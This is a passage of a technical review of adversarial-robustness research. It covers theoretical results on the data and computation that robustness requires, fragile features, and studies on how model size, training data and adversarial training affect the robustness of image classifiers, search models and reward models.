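where θ is an unknown vector of d numbers with length about √d. The noise adds an independent Gaussian error, with standard deviation σ, to each coordinate. Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4), so a single coordinate is mostly noise.

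One example is enough for good ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example x by its label y and uses the result, yx, as the weights of a linear classifier. Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5 and the entries of θ come from a standard Gaussian distribution. The score in favour of the correct class then averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier errs on roughly one in 20,000 new inputs.

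A robust classifier also exists, with θ as its weights, but the learner can't simply use it because it doesn't know θ. If an attacker changed every coordinate by up to 0.9, this classifier's average score would fall from 10,000 to about 2,800, but the score's standard deviation would be only 500, so the attack would almost never succeed.

A short proof shows that no algorithm can overcome this problem. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is z, the average of the vectors yx shrunk towards zero. Given only these examples, new inputs of class 1 follow a Gaussian distribution centred on z, and new inputs of class −1 follow one of the same shape centred on −z. If the attacker subtracts z from the class 1 inputs and adds it to the class −1 inputs, both classes follow the same distribution, centred on zero, and no classifier can do better than guessing.

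This attack is permitted if no entry of z is larger than ε. The longer version of *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) shows that the entries have a standard deviation of √(n/(σ² + n)), so they are small when there are few examples. After one example in the case above, the standard deviation is about 0.2, and all 10,000 entries are below 0.9 with a probability of about 96%. The expected error under attack is therefore at least 48% for any model and any amount of computation. With the simple averaging method, about 60 examples reduce this error to around 1%.

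In general, the number of examples required for robustness lies between

cε²√d / log d and c′ε²√d,

for constants c and c′, while one example suffices for ordinary accuracy. Flexibility is irrelevant in this task. As Schmidt and colleagues point out, a linear classifier achieves the best possible robustness, and a richer model would face the same shortage of information.

They found signs of the same shortage in real images. A wide residual network trained against PGD on CIFAR-10 fitted the whole training set even under attack, but on test images its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and only 47% under attack. The network therefore had enough capacity to classify its training images robustly. The more direct interpretation is that it learned robust answers for those particular images that did not carry over to others. Li and colleagues' alternative, that new images require a larger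 network than the training images do, is still possible.

The researchers also varied the number of training images. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. For each number of images, they reported the best result among the network sizes they tried, so a poor choice of size is less likely to explain the difference. But they also added a larger network on SVHN to do well against larger perturbations, so data and capacity can both limit the same experiment.

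### When a non-linear classifier needs less data

Schmidt and colleagues' second task supports the flexibility argument. Each coordinate of θ is now 1 or −1. Each coordinate of the input equals the corresponding coordinate of yθ with probability ½ + τ, and its opposite otherwise. Nakkiran's simpler construction is the same kind of task, except that the learner knows θ in advance.

One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, but an attacker can defeat the linear classifier by shifting every coordinate slightly, as in Nakkiran's task. More examples improve the weights, and Schmidt and colleagues prove that the number a linear classifier needs to resist the attack grows at least as fast as ε²d/log d. Above ε = 3τ, no linear classifier has a small error under attack, however many examples it learns from.

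Rounding each coordinate first, as in Nakkiran's task, undoes every attack with ε below 1, so the classifier needs only one example. A slightly richer model class therefore removes the extra demand for data in this task, which means that linear models lack flexibility as well as data. Whether the data or the model limits robustness depends on the distribution of the inputs.

An experiment on MNIST complicates this support. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a network with fixed thresholds on the pixel values, and the network reached good robust accuracy with significantly fewer training images. Even with standard training, it was nearly as robust as the best published models against perturbations of 0.1. But the original network could already have learned those thresholds, so fixing them made the network less flexible. The improvement came from a non-linearity suited to nearly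 black-and-white images. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values vary continuously, the same change made no significant difference.

Schmidt and colleagues conclude that knowledge built into a model can substitute for data. They also say their Gaussian result might not apply to photographs, because photographs may have much less noise, or because an algorithm may do well on their particular structure while failing on most other tasks.

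*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) takes the data argument further. Its "No Free Robustness" theorem states that for any number of training examples, there is a family of two-class tasks that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, yet every learning algorithm's robust accuracy, averaged over the family, is below 51%. This holds even though some learning algorithm finds a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy on every task in the family.

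In these tasks, the sign of the last coordinate always gives the label, so a linear classifier is perfect without an attacker. The attacker must be able to spoil that coordinate, or the same classifier would be robust. The learner therefore has to rely on the other coordinates, and n examples are too few to learn how those relate to the label. This theorem holds for networks of unlimited size, unlike the theorem of Li and colleagues, which concerns the number of parameters. It averages over tasks with no helpful regularity, so it does not establish how much data is needed to classify photographs robustly.

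### Fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks are fragile because they have learned patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label y, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive even when an attacker perturbs each input to make y·f(x) as small as possible. Training for accuracy rewards every useful feature, including those that an attacker can easily reverse.

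A small example shows why extra flexibility may not make a classifier more robust. Suppose two measurements, A and B, average 1 and 0.1 in one class and −1 and −0.1 in the other, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in A and 0.05 in B. The most accurate classifier is linear, with a weight of 1 on A and 40 on B, because B is so precise. It misclassifies 1.3% of inputs, but on average a change of about 0.13 to an input is enough to cause an error. If the classifier used only A, an attacker would typically need a change of about 1, but the classifier would misclassify 16% of inputs. No classifier is more accurate than the linear one that uses both measurements, so a large network trained only for accuracy should learn the same fragile rule.

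To test whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues assigned new target labels to CIFAR-10 images. They perturbed each image slightly until a standard network gave it the target label, then added it to a new training set under that label. To a person, the whole set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats. The researchers trained new networks on this set in the standard way and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels.

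| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% in the last row is more striking, because a network that relied on the visible objects would score close to zero. If every dog was labeled "cat" in training, for example, such a network would call test dogs cats. The 43.7% must therefore come from the faint patterns that the perturbations added, so those patterns also occur in ordinary images and predict their true classes.

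In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from the training images. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in nearly the same way. Networks with standard training on the adjusted images had good accuracy on the original test set and considerable robustness. When they used a standard network to make the adjusted images, accuracy was again good but there was almost no robustness. Both results held when the newly trained networks had a different architecture from the one used to make the images.

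This result is some evidence against the flexibility argument, because an ordinary architecture became more robust when only the data changed. The architecture could already represent a more robust function, so a lack of flexibility does not explain its fragility on the original images. But the robust features came from a network that had already undergone adversarial training, so the experiment does not show whether a larger network would have found better ones. Removing the fragile features also removes information about the label, and if the remaining features are harder to compute, a network may need more capacity to stay accurate.

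Researchers disagree about how much the experiments explain. Ilyas and colleagues report Goh's finding that the random-label set leaks a small amount of robust information, enough for a network trained on it to gain some test accuracy. Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations from which a network learns nothing useful about the real classes, so some adversarial examples are only defects in a model. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can also have other causes. They claim that networks will remain vulnerable as long as useful fragile features exist and nothing in training discourages their use.

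They also think the need for more data follows from their account. If adversarial training makes a network ignore part of the information in each image, the network should need more images to learn equally well.

### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

A learner may have enough data and still fail for lack of computing time. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) prove that, for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, an algorithm allowed exponential time can find one from relatively few examples.

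A learner can have enough data to find a robust classifier but not enough time. Suppose it must choose from a list of 2^100 classifiers, at least one of them perfectly robust. It could test each one against every permitted perturbation of the training examples and keep one that makes no errors. With about 7,400 examples, it could be 99% confident that the chosen classifier's error under attack on new inputs is at most 1%. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length, but the search time grows in proportion to the length, and no computer could test 2^100 candidates.

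This is compatible with the result of Schmidt and colleagues, because the number of examples needed for robustness can be small relative to the computing time and still be many times the number needed for ordinary accuracy.

Bubeck and colleagues then construct a task that no efficient algorithm in the statistical query model can learn robustly, even against small perturbations. There is enough information for exhaustive search to learn it robustly even against large ones, and a linear classifier learns it easily when there is no attacker. Algorithms in the statistical query model obtain approximate averages over the data instead of inspecting single examples. Gradient descent roughly fits this description, since the gradient of the average loss is itself an average.

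A sequel, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), strengthened the earlier result in two ways. The robust classifier in its new task tolerates perturbations about as large as the inputs. The difficulty of learning the task now follows from a standard cryptographic assumption and no longer depends on restricting the learner to statistical queries. Pseudo-random generators turn a short random string into a long one that no efficient program can tell from a truly random string.

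On such tasks, a larger network might well be able to represent the robust classifier, but nobody could train it to. In Nakkiran's second construction, by contrast, the robust classifier is itself slow to compute. Classifying natural images may not resemble either task. Ilyas and colleagues note that Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, like Nakkiran, add to each input a faint signal that encodes its true label, so both constructions contain a fragile feature by design. Adversarial training also makes real networks partly robust in a practical amount of time, which would be impossible under the strict hardness results if classifying photographs were a task of that kind.

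### Gradient methods that reach fragile networks

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir study networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In the settings they identify, there are robust networks that classify the training examples correctly, but gradient flow converges to a fragile one.

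Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, further training can keep reducing the usual loss by making the scores larger. Earlier work showed that if the loss falls to zero, the direction of the parameter vector converges to one that satisfies the first-order conditions of a maximum-margin problem, which is to find the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 for its own class. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir prove that, under their assumptions about the data, every network satisfying those conditions is fragile.

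This result is surprising because margins usually suggest safety. It is possible because the margin here is relative to the size of the weights, whereas robustness depends on distances between inputs. A simplified case shows that a classifier can be far less robust than the distances between examples allow. It has 900 training examples in 10,000 dimensions, all at right angles to one another and each of length 100. Adding them up with their labels as signs, and dividing by 10,000, gives the weights of a linear classifier that scores every example exactly 1 or −1. All 900 examples contribute to its slope, and a perturbation of length 3.3 along the weights brings any example's score to zero. Yet the examples are about 141 apart, so a classifier that copies the label of the nearest one withstands perturbations of up to about 70.

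A network with enough hidden units could respond to each example separately and be much more robust than the linear classifier. The theorem implies that gradient flow's bias toward small weights leads it away from such solutions. The same small perturbation can also change the labels that the trained network gives to many examples.

In their experiments, making the hidden layer wider did not affect the size of the perturbation that changed the labels. This conflicts directly with the expectation that more flexible networks will be more robust. The wider networks could represent more functions, but training did not select the additional ones.

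The proof covers only datasets with fewer examples than input dimensions, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 3,072 dimensions. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir found that the same perturbation still changed almost all the labels in much larger datasets, which suggests that the effect extends beyond the datasets the proof covers. However, their networks have a single hidden layer, and the theorem concerns standard training. Adversarial training replaces the loss that produces this preference with one that penalises label changes near the training examples, so the result does not imply that extra width is useless in adversarial training.

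## Do larger models become more robust when trained only for accuracy?

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir found that widening a network with one hidden layer did not make it harder to attack after standard training. Comparing larger and smaller deep networks after standard training is the most direct test of whether flexibility alone brings robustness, because this training does not reward robustness. But larger models are usually also more accurate, newer in design and trained on more data, and any of these could affect their robustness.

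### Networks of different designs

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 ImageNet classifiers with 0.5 to 144 million parameters, drawn from seven design families ranging from AlexNet (2012) to NASNet (2017). With full access to each network's parameters, the researchers looked for the smallest perturbation that would make the network give a randomly chosen wrong label. The strongest attacks almost always succeeded, so the useful measure of robustness was the size of the perturbation they needed.

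The number of parameters was a poor predictor of how much an attacker must change an image to fool a network. AlexNet, with 60 million parameters, was the most robust network tested. ResNet-v2-152 has almost exactly as many, but on the line fitted by Su and colleagues, an attacker needs to change pixel values by only about 0.018 to fool it, compared with 0.038 for AlexNet. Networks of the same family were about equally robust whatever their size, and the researchers conclude that architecture matters more than size.

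Comparisons within an architecture family are more relevant to the flexibility argument, since the design stays roughly the same. Deeper ResNets, Inception networks and DenseNets were only slightly more robust to ℓ∞ attacks than shallower ones, even though the deepest ResNet has more than twice as many parameters as the shallowest.

The study is better known for its finding that accurate networks are less robust. On the fitted line, halving a network's error reduces the perturbation it can withstand by about 0.02, which is more than half of what AlexNet can withstand. This trend would make large models less robust, since they are usually the most accurate. But the researchers fitted the line to only six of the 18 networks, those on the Pareto frontier, for which no other network is both more accurate and more robust. Among networks selected this way, a more accurate one has to be less robust,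 so the selection guarantees the downward slope. MobileNet-0.50-160, which is both inaccurate and fragile, does not fit the pattern.

*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) compared networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Attacks had similar effects on E-Net, which has 1.5 megabytes of parameters, and Dilated-Net, which has 512.6 megabytes. The most robust network was neither the largest nor the most accurate. The paper argues that parameter counts do not fairly compare the capacity of networks with different structures. That is a reason not to treat these results as strong evidence against the flexibility argument.

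### Separating robustness from accuracy

A network's robust accuracy cannot exceed its ordinary accuracy, so larger networks may have higher robust accuracy simply because they make fewer mistakes without an attack. Suppose a small network labels 50% of images correctly without an attack and 10% under attack, while a larger one labels 70% and 14% correctly. The larger network has higher robust accuracy, but the attack succeeds on four fifths of the images that each network would otherwise label correctly.

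Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, tried to allow for this. He used only standard training on 26 small convolutional networks, ranging from about 10,000 to 1 million parameters, with MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (images of clothing) as the datasets. He trained each network five times, then tested it with the one-step attack and twenty steps of PGD.

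Borji first plotted the average of ordinary and robust accuracy, and found that it rose with the number of parameters. This average exaggerates any link between size and robustness. In the example above, it rises from 30% to 42% although the attack success rate does not change. When he divided the results by each network's ordinary accuracy, the relationship with size weakened but remained. Accuracy therefore explains part, and possibly most, of the apparent benefit of size. The benefit also levelled off among the larger networks, some of which were less robust than smaller ones.

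Borji sees these results as support for Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness. They are compatible with the law, but it does not predict that larger networks will be more robust after standard training.

Some of the remaining benefit may be due to the choice of attack. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* found that the typical size of the gradients fell as networks became wider. This would explain why the wider networks resisted attacks that follow the gradient of the loss but not Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses differences between the raw output scores. Borji used only attacks on the loss, so his larger networks may have had the same advantage.

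### Natural corruptions and optimized attacks

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, report a much clearer benefit of size. They tested 36 image models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and fitted the line

attack success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 log₁₀(number of parameters).

Each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the success rate by 13.39 percentage points. On the line, the rate is about 42% for a model the size of ResNet50 (25.6 million parameters) and 20% for one with 1.14 billion.

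However, the perturbations behind these figures differ greatly from those in the other studies. The success rate is the equally weighted average of six categories.

| Category | Images shown to the model |
|---|---|
| Random perturbations | Photographs with random changes to hue, saturation, contrast or brightness |
| Geometric masks, version 1 | Photographs under a partly transparent pattern of circles |
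| Geometric masks, version 2 | Photographs under partly transparent patterns of polygons |
| COCO Objects | The main object, cut out and placed on a black or noisy background |
| ImageNet-C | Photographs with noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortion |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sketches, embroidery and other depictions of the same classes |

Zimmerli and colleagues call these changes black-box attacks because they require no knowledge of the model, but they also involve no search for an input that the model misclassifies. They have no size limit, and many are obvious to a person. The fitted line therefore describes how well models classify corrupted or unusual images, not how far an image is from the nearest change of label. These two kinds of robustness can differ greatly, as they did for Fawzi and colleagues' linear classifiers under random noise.

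An average over fixed changes also understates what an attacker could do just by choosing among them. One model, a version of CLIP, classifies images by matching them to short captions. The changes had an average success rate of 24.0% against it, but the most opaque circle mask succeeded on 87.7% of the images it had classified correctly. For all 36 models, the most damaging change was one of the masks.

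Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks on these models to future work. The 13.39-point figure is therefore evidence that larger models tolerate corruption better, but it is not strong evidence about their adversarial robustness.

### Data and training method at a fixed size

Even for corrupted images, size may not explain all of the improvement. Training sets for the 36 models ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, and larger models tended to have larger training sets (correlation 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in model size lowered the success rate by 12.53 points, while a tenfold increase in data lowered it by only 0.46 points. But the number of images is a crude measure of training data, and the fit does not account for image quality, architecture or training method.

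Comparisons between models of the same size suggest that these omissions matter. Four versions of CLIP, each with 428 million parameters, had average success rates between 18.5% and 27.1%. On the fitted line, a difference that large corresponds to a more than fourfold difference in model size. Two of the four learned from 2 billion images each but differed by 5.5 points, so the amount of data cannot explain that gap.

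Training on the perturbations had a larger effect. The researchers continued training a ResNet50 on a mixture of ordinary images and images under a polygon mask. On a ten-class test with a harsher mask, its accuracy rose to 87%, compared with 26% for the original ResNet50. This matched DINOv2-B, which is more than three times the size. The original ResNet50 had enough parameters to resist the masks but had not learned to. However, the retrained model's robustness did not carry over well to masks in unfamiliar colours.

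The best evidence that size itself has an effect comes from the DINOv2 family. Its four models range from 23 million to 1.14 billion parameters and were trained on the same 142 million selected images. The success rate fell as the models grew, and the largest had the lowest rate of all 36 models, at 10.3%. Size therefore probably helps with natural corruption when the training data stay the same.

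### Search models under attack

Results for text models also differ between natural changes and optimized attacks. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, studied search models that convert queries and documents into vectors and rank documents by similarity. They trained versions of the language model BERT, with roughly 0.5 to 82 million parameters, on the same data. To attack a model, they took documents it had ranked low for a query and replaced important words with synonyms to move the documents up the ranking.

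The researchers measured performance with a loss, for which lower values are better, and tried to fit it with a scaling law of the form

L = (M/N)^μ + δ,

where N is the number of parameters and the other symbols on the right are constants. After standard training, the loss on unfamiliar kinds of documents followed such a curve closely. The loss under attack generally fell with size too, but it fluctuated too much for the researchers to fit a curve. They suggest that this is because each attack exploits the particular weaknesses of one model. The paper's abstract states without qualification that adversarial robustness follows a scaling law, but its experiments support this only for models with adversarial training.

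After adversarial training, the curve explained about 91% of the variation in the loss under attack. With fitted constants of M = 694,000, μ = 1.14 and δ = 0.22, it gives a loss of about 1.22 at 694,000 parameters, 0.29 at 6.9 million and 0.23 at 69 million. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the first tenfold increase in parameters, and a much larger model of this type would gain very little more.

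After standard training, larger models were generally more robust, but the results were too noisy to reliably predict how well a particular model will withstand attack from its size alone.

### Reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked three reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. As far as the researchers know, none had adversarial training.

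In three of their attacks, a search edits the worse of two answers until the model scores it above the better one or the search reaches 512 steps. In the fourth, the attacker inserts an unrelated sentence into the good answer and succeeds if the score rises. The table gives the success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets. Failed searches count as 512 steps.

| Attack | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
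|---|---|---|---|
| Simple character and word edits | 86.0% (198) | 57.3% (347) | 84.0% (215) |
| Gradient-guided word replacement | 86.3% (230) | 68.3% (308) | 88.0% (166) |
| Replacement with plausible words | 95.0% (111) | 89.7% (180) | 93.7% (118) |
| Inserted sentence | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The 3-billion-parameter model is the most robust to all three editing attacks, while the 8-billion-parameter model is about as easy to defeat as the smallest one. Inserting sentences succeeds more often against larger models, although success rates are low at every size. Tamber and colleagues conclude that robustness does not necessarily increase with a model's size or effectiveness at its task.

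These three models show that the largest is not always the most robust, but three are too few to establish a trend. The two smaller models started from Llama 3.2 and the largest from Llama 3.1, so the drop in robustness at 8 billion parameters could come from the starting model rather than the size.

Training data may matter more than size here too. Tamber and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model from the same version of Llama as the Skywork one, but with far fewer examples of human preferences. Simple edits defeated it 93.3% of the time, compared with 57.3% for the Skywork model. This gap is larger than the gap between any two of the three sizes, though the two tests may not have used the same prompts.

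### A controlled test

Changing the size of a single design while keeping the data the same would remove most of these confounders. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes an experiment close to this. The experimenters started with Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with about 24 million parameters, and multiplied the number of filters in every layer by a chosen factor. At each size, they trained one network with adversarial training and one without.

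Without adversarial training, robustness was highest at an intermediate size and then declined. The paper suggests that the largest networks may have overfitted. With adversarial training, robustness rose with size, except in some cases under multi-step attacks. The decline without adversarial training counts against the idea that flexibility alone is enough for robustness. But the experiment used only one network per setting, so chance differences between training runs could have affected which size was most robust. It also varied the networks' width but not their depth.

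A more decisive experiment would vary depth and width separately, because they had different effects in Fawzi and colleagues' small networks. It would train several networks of each size on the same images and compare them both at equal ordinary accuracy and after full training.

The attacks would also have to adapt to each network, because a fixed setting can be misleading. When Su and colleagues required the wrong label to win by a large fixed margin, attacks on MobileNet-0.50-160 almost never succeeded, because its output scores covered a different range from those of other networks. Yet it was one of the most fragile networks by perturbation size. Measured robustness also depends on how thorough the attack is. In a test by Tamber and colleagues, adversarial training lowered the attack success rate against a search model by 63 percentage points under a modest attack, but by only 22 under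 a more thorough one.

For each image, the experimenters would run several kinds of attack, including one that uses no gradients, and extend the search until they stopped finding shorter perturbations. They would then record the shortest perturbation found by any attack. If its length grew steadily with network size among equally accurate networks, flexibility by itself would be improving robustness. If it did not, the larger networks might still be capable of more robust solutions that standard training does not find.

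## Do larger image classifiers become more robust when trained against attacks?

Adversarial training directly rewards robustness, so it is better than standard training for testing whether small networks lack the capacity to be robust. Larger image classifiers usually become more robust than smaller ones when trained this way. But the gains are small relative to the increase in size, and researchers have increased robustness more by improving the training images.

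### Gains from depth and width

Mądry and colleagues gained about two points of robust accuracy by making a CIFAR-10 network much wider. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale*, studied depth on ImageNet. Adding layers beyond about 150 brings little further accuracy in standard training, but they found that robustness kept improving up to 638 layers in adversarial training. They concluded that networks considered deep for ordinary classification are still shallow for robust classification.

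Gowal, Qin and colleagues (*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, 2020) increased both the depth and width of WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10. These networks are named for their number of layers and width factor. WideResNet-28-10 has 36 million parameters and WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million. Three later studies trained the same two designs on images from generative models: *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023). The table gives the robust accuracy that RobustBench lists for each network at the 8/255 limit. Two of the studies also trained a much smaller ResNet-18.

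| Study | Added training images | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal, Qin and colleagues | Real photographs | | 62.76% | 65.87% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 1 million generated | 56.66% | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues | 100 million generated | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 million generated (smaller network), 50 million (larger) | | 67.31% | 70.69% |

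In every row, the network with seven times as many parameters is about three points more robust. Higher accuracy on unperturbed images does not explain all of this gain. In the study by Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10 have almost the same accuracy on those images (87.35% and 87.50%), yet their robust accuracies differ by 4.9 points. Of the images each network labels correctly when unperturbed, attacks succeed on 33.0% for ResNet-18, 27.6% for WideResNet-28-10 and 25.5% for WideResNet-70-16. These comparisons are better evidence that size helps than any from standard training, because the design family, data and training method differ little within a row.

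Differences between the rows are larger. WideResNet-28-10 gained 6.6 points between the 2021 study with 1 million generated images and the 2023 study, with no change in size. Wang and colleagues' 36-million-parameter network is more robust than any 267-million-parameter network from the three earlier studies. Those older networks were therefore large enough to be more robust than their training made them.

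Size also seems to help less when data are scarce. *LAS-AT* (2022) trained WideResNets on only the original CIFAR-10 images. Moving from WideResNet-34-10 to WideResNet-70-16, which has roughly six times as many parameters, raised robust accuracy only from 56.26% to 57.61%.

### What extra computation buys

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) studied how much adversarial training could improve with more computation. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, with 36 to 266 million parameters. They also varied the length of training, the number of attack steps, the loss, the activation function and whether the training data included a million generated images.

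Some of the networks used the objective of Mądry and colleagues. Others used TRADES, a common alternative with the loss

ℓ(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) ).

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss on the unperturbed image. The KL term is the largest change an attacker can cause in the network's class probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Raising β makes the network's predictions more stable under attack but usually lowers its accuracy on unperturbed images.

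Debenedetti and colleagues sorted their runs into 19 groups by the amount of computation, took the most robust network in each group and fitted

robust accuracy = C × (computation)^α.

The fitted exponent α was 0.01, so ten times the computation multiplies robust accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023. That would raise 60% to 61.4%. Electricity use rose almost in proportion to computation. The researchers conclude that extra computation improves robustness in adversarial training much less than it improves accuracy in standard training.

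The evidence for that contrast is weak because Debenedetti and colleagues took the standard-training result from earlier work instead of running the comparison themselves. An exponent fitted to accuracy is also hard to compare across tasks. If ten times as much computation raised a standard network's accuracy from 95% to 97.2%, the exponent would also be 0.01, even though its errors would fall by nearly half. The networks also used their computation in different ways, so the fit does not isolate the effect of size.

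Details of the training procedure mattered more than a large amount of computation. When the researchers repeated the setup of Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues with a million generated images, they reached a robust accuracy of 59.92%, compared with 63.58% in the original paper. They checked their code and settings but could not find the reason. According to their formula, even a hundredfold increase in computation would not close that gap.

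In their other analysis, which is more informative about flexibility, they trained a simple model to predict robust accuracy from the training settings. The most useful predictors were generated data, the choice of loss and the number of parameters. Without generated images, results depended heavily on the loss and on whether the weights were averaged over time. With generated images, those choices mattered less and network size more. This fits the leaderboard scores, which increase more with network size in studies that used extra images.

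### Dividing computation between model and data

Bartoldson and colleagues examined model size and data together. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 to 100 million generated images, and each network saw almost every image only once. The images came from seven generators or generator settings and varied in quality, which the researchers measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a perfect match scores zero. The best images scored 1.65 and the worst 35.54.

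They then fitted the loss on attacked test images. For images of perfect quality, their main formula is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The fitted constants are A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. A/N^α is the loss that a larger network would remove, and B/D^β is the loss that more images would remove. E would remain however large the network and the dataset became. With imperfect images, E is higher and B also changes.

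To turn losses into accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L.

These accuracies refer to a 40-step PGD attack and are typically about one point higher than under AutoAttack.

The constants make it possible to estimate how much of a network's weakness is due to its size. For the largest of the eight networks, with 316 million parameters and 100 million training images of the best available quality, the formula gives a robust accuracy of about 71%. Making the network infinitely large would add 4.6 points. Unlimited images of the same quality would then add 8.2 points, and perfect images a further 6.1. The other 10 points come from the constant E, which would remain even then. Limited size therefore accounts for less of this network's shortfall than any of the other three factors.

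Size matters more at the small end of the range. By the formula, growing from 6 to 316 million parameters adds about 7 points when the data stay the same. The real difference may be larger, because the smallest network did worse than a single smooth formula predicts when trained on many good images. Bartoldson and colleagues excluded networks below 100 million parameters with more than 10 million good images from the main fit. They describe the small networks as underfitting, as one would expect if those networks lacked capacity.

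A trainer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger network and more images, because the computation needed is roughly 7,822 × N × D operations. Minimizing the loss under that constraint gives

N ∝ (computation)^0.48 and D ∝ (computation)^0.52.

With a hundred times the budget, the best network is about 9 times larger and learns from about 11 times as many images. The two grow at nearly the same rate because the exponents α and β are almost equal. When the images are poor, the best split favors a larger network, because additional poor images help little. On the worst set, a different fitting method gave exponents of 0.73 for the network and 0.27 for the data.

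Bartoldson and colleagues tested the advice by training a 79-million-parameter network, WideResNet-82-8, with the same amount of computation that Wang and colleagues had used for their 267-million-parameter network. The smaller network reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. They conclude that the larger network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on.

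However, the comparison changes more than the balance between size and data. RobustBench lists 300 million generated images for the smaller network and 50 million for the larger one, and some of the new images were of higher quality. The constants above suggest that rebalancing alone should gain only about 0.4 points, less than half of the observed 0.9. The balance also does not need to be exact. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving the size of an optimal network and compensating with more data takes only about 10% more computation. This is often worthwhile, because a smaller network needs less computation each time someone uses it.

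Their most robust network, WideResNet-94-16, has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million different generated images and the original CIFAR-10 set. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unperturbed images. It has more than four times as many parameters as WideResNet-82-8 and trained on more data, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is only 2.1 points higher.

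### The predicted plateau

If N and D grow without limit and the images are perfect, only E = 0.48 remains, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. With the best images available, the limit is about 84%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to 90% would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the most advanced graphics processors of the time. Their best network took a little over 10^21 operations. At 10^30 operations, their formula implies a network with more than a trillion parameters to classify 32-by-32-pixel images into ten classes.

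This prediction extrapolates to a network several thousand times larger than the largest in the fit, and the fitted networks span a factor of only about 50 in size. The researchers also fitted a formula that treats image quality differently. It gives an E of 0.52, which the same conversion turns into a plateau of about 87%. The linear relation between loss and accuracy may not hold at losses far below those observed. The fit also covers only WideResNets trained with one method, so a better design or training method could have a different floor. The researchers consider scaling the present algorithms and architectures impractical, so they call for better ones.

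Networks become more robust as they grow, up to the largest sizes tested on this task. But if the formula is right, no WideResNet of any size would be fully robust after this kind of training. The prediction therefore doesn't support explaining the vulnerability simply as a result of too little or too much capacity.

### Images that no longer fit their labels

One possible reason for the plateau is that some attacked images have no correct answer. A change of 8/255 in every pixel is hard to see in a large photograph, but in a very small one it can sometimes make an object unrecognizable or make it look like something else. Bartoldson and colleagues found an attacked picture of a horse that people no longer recognized. If an attack makes a picture look like a dog and the classifier labels it "dog", the benchmark still counts an error.

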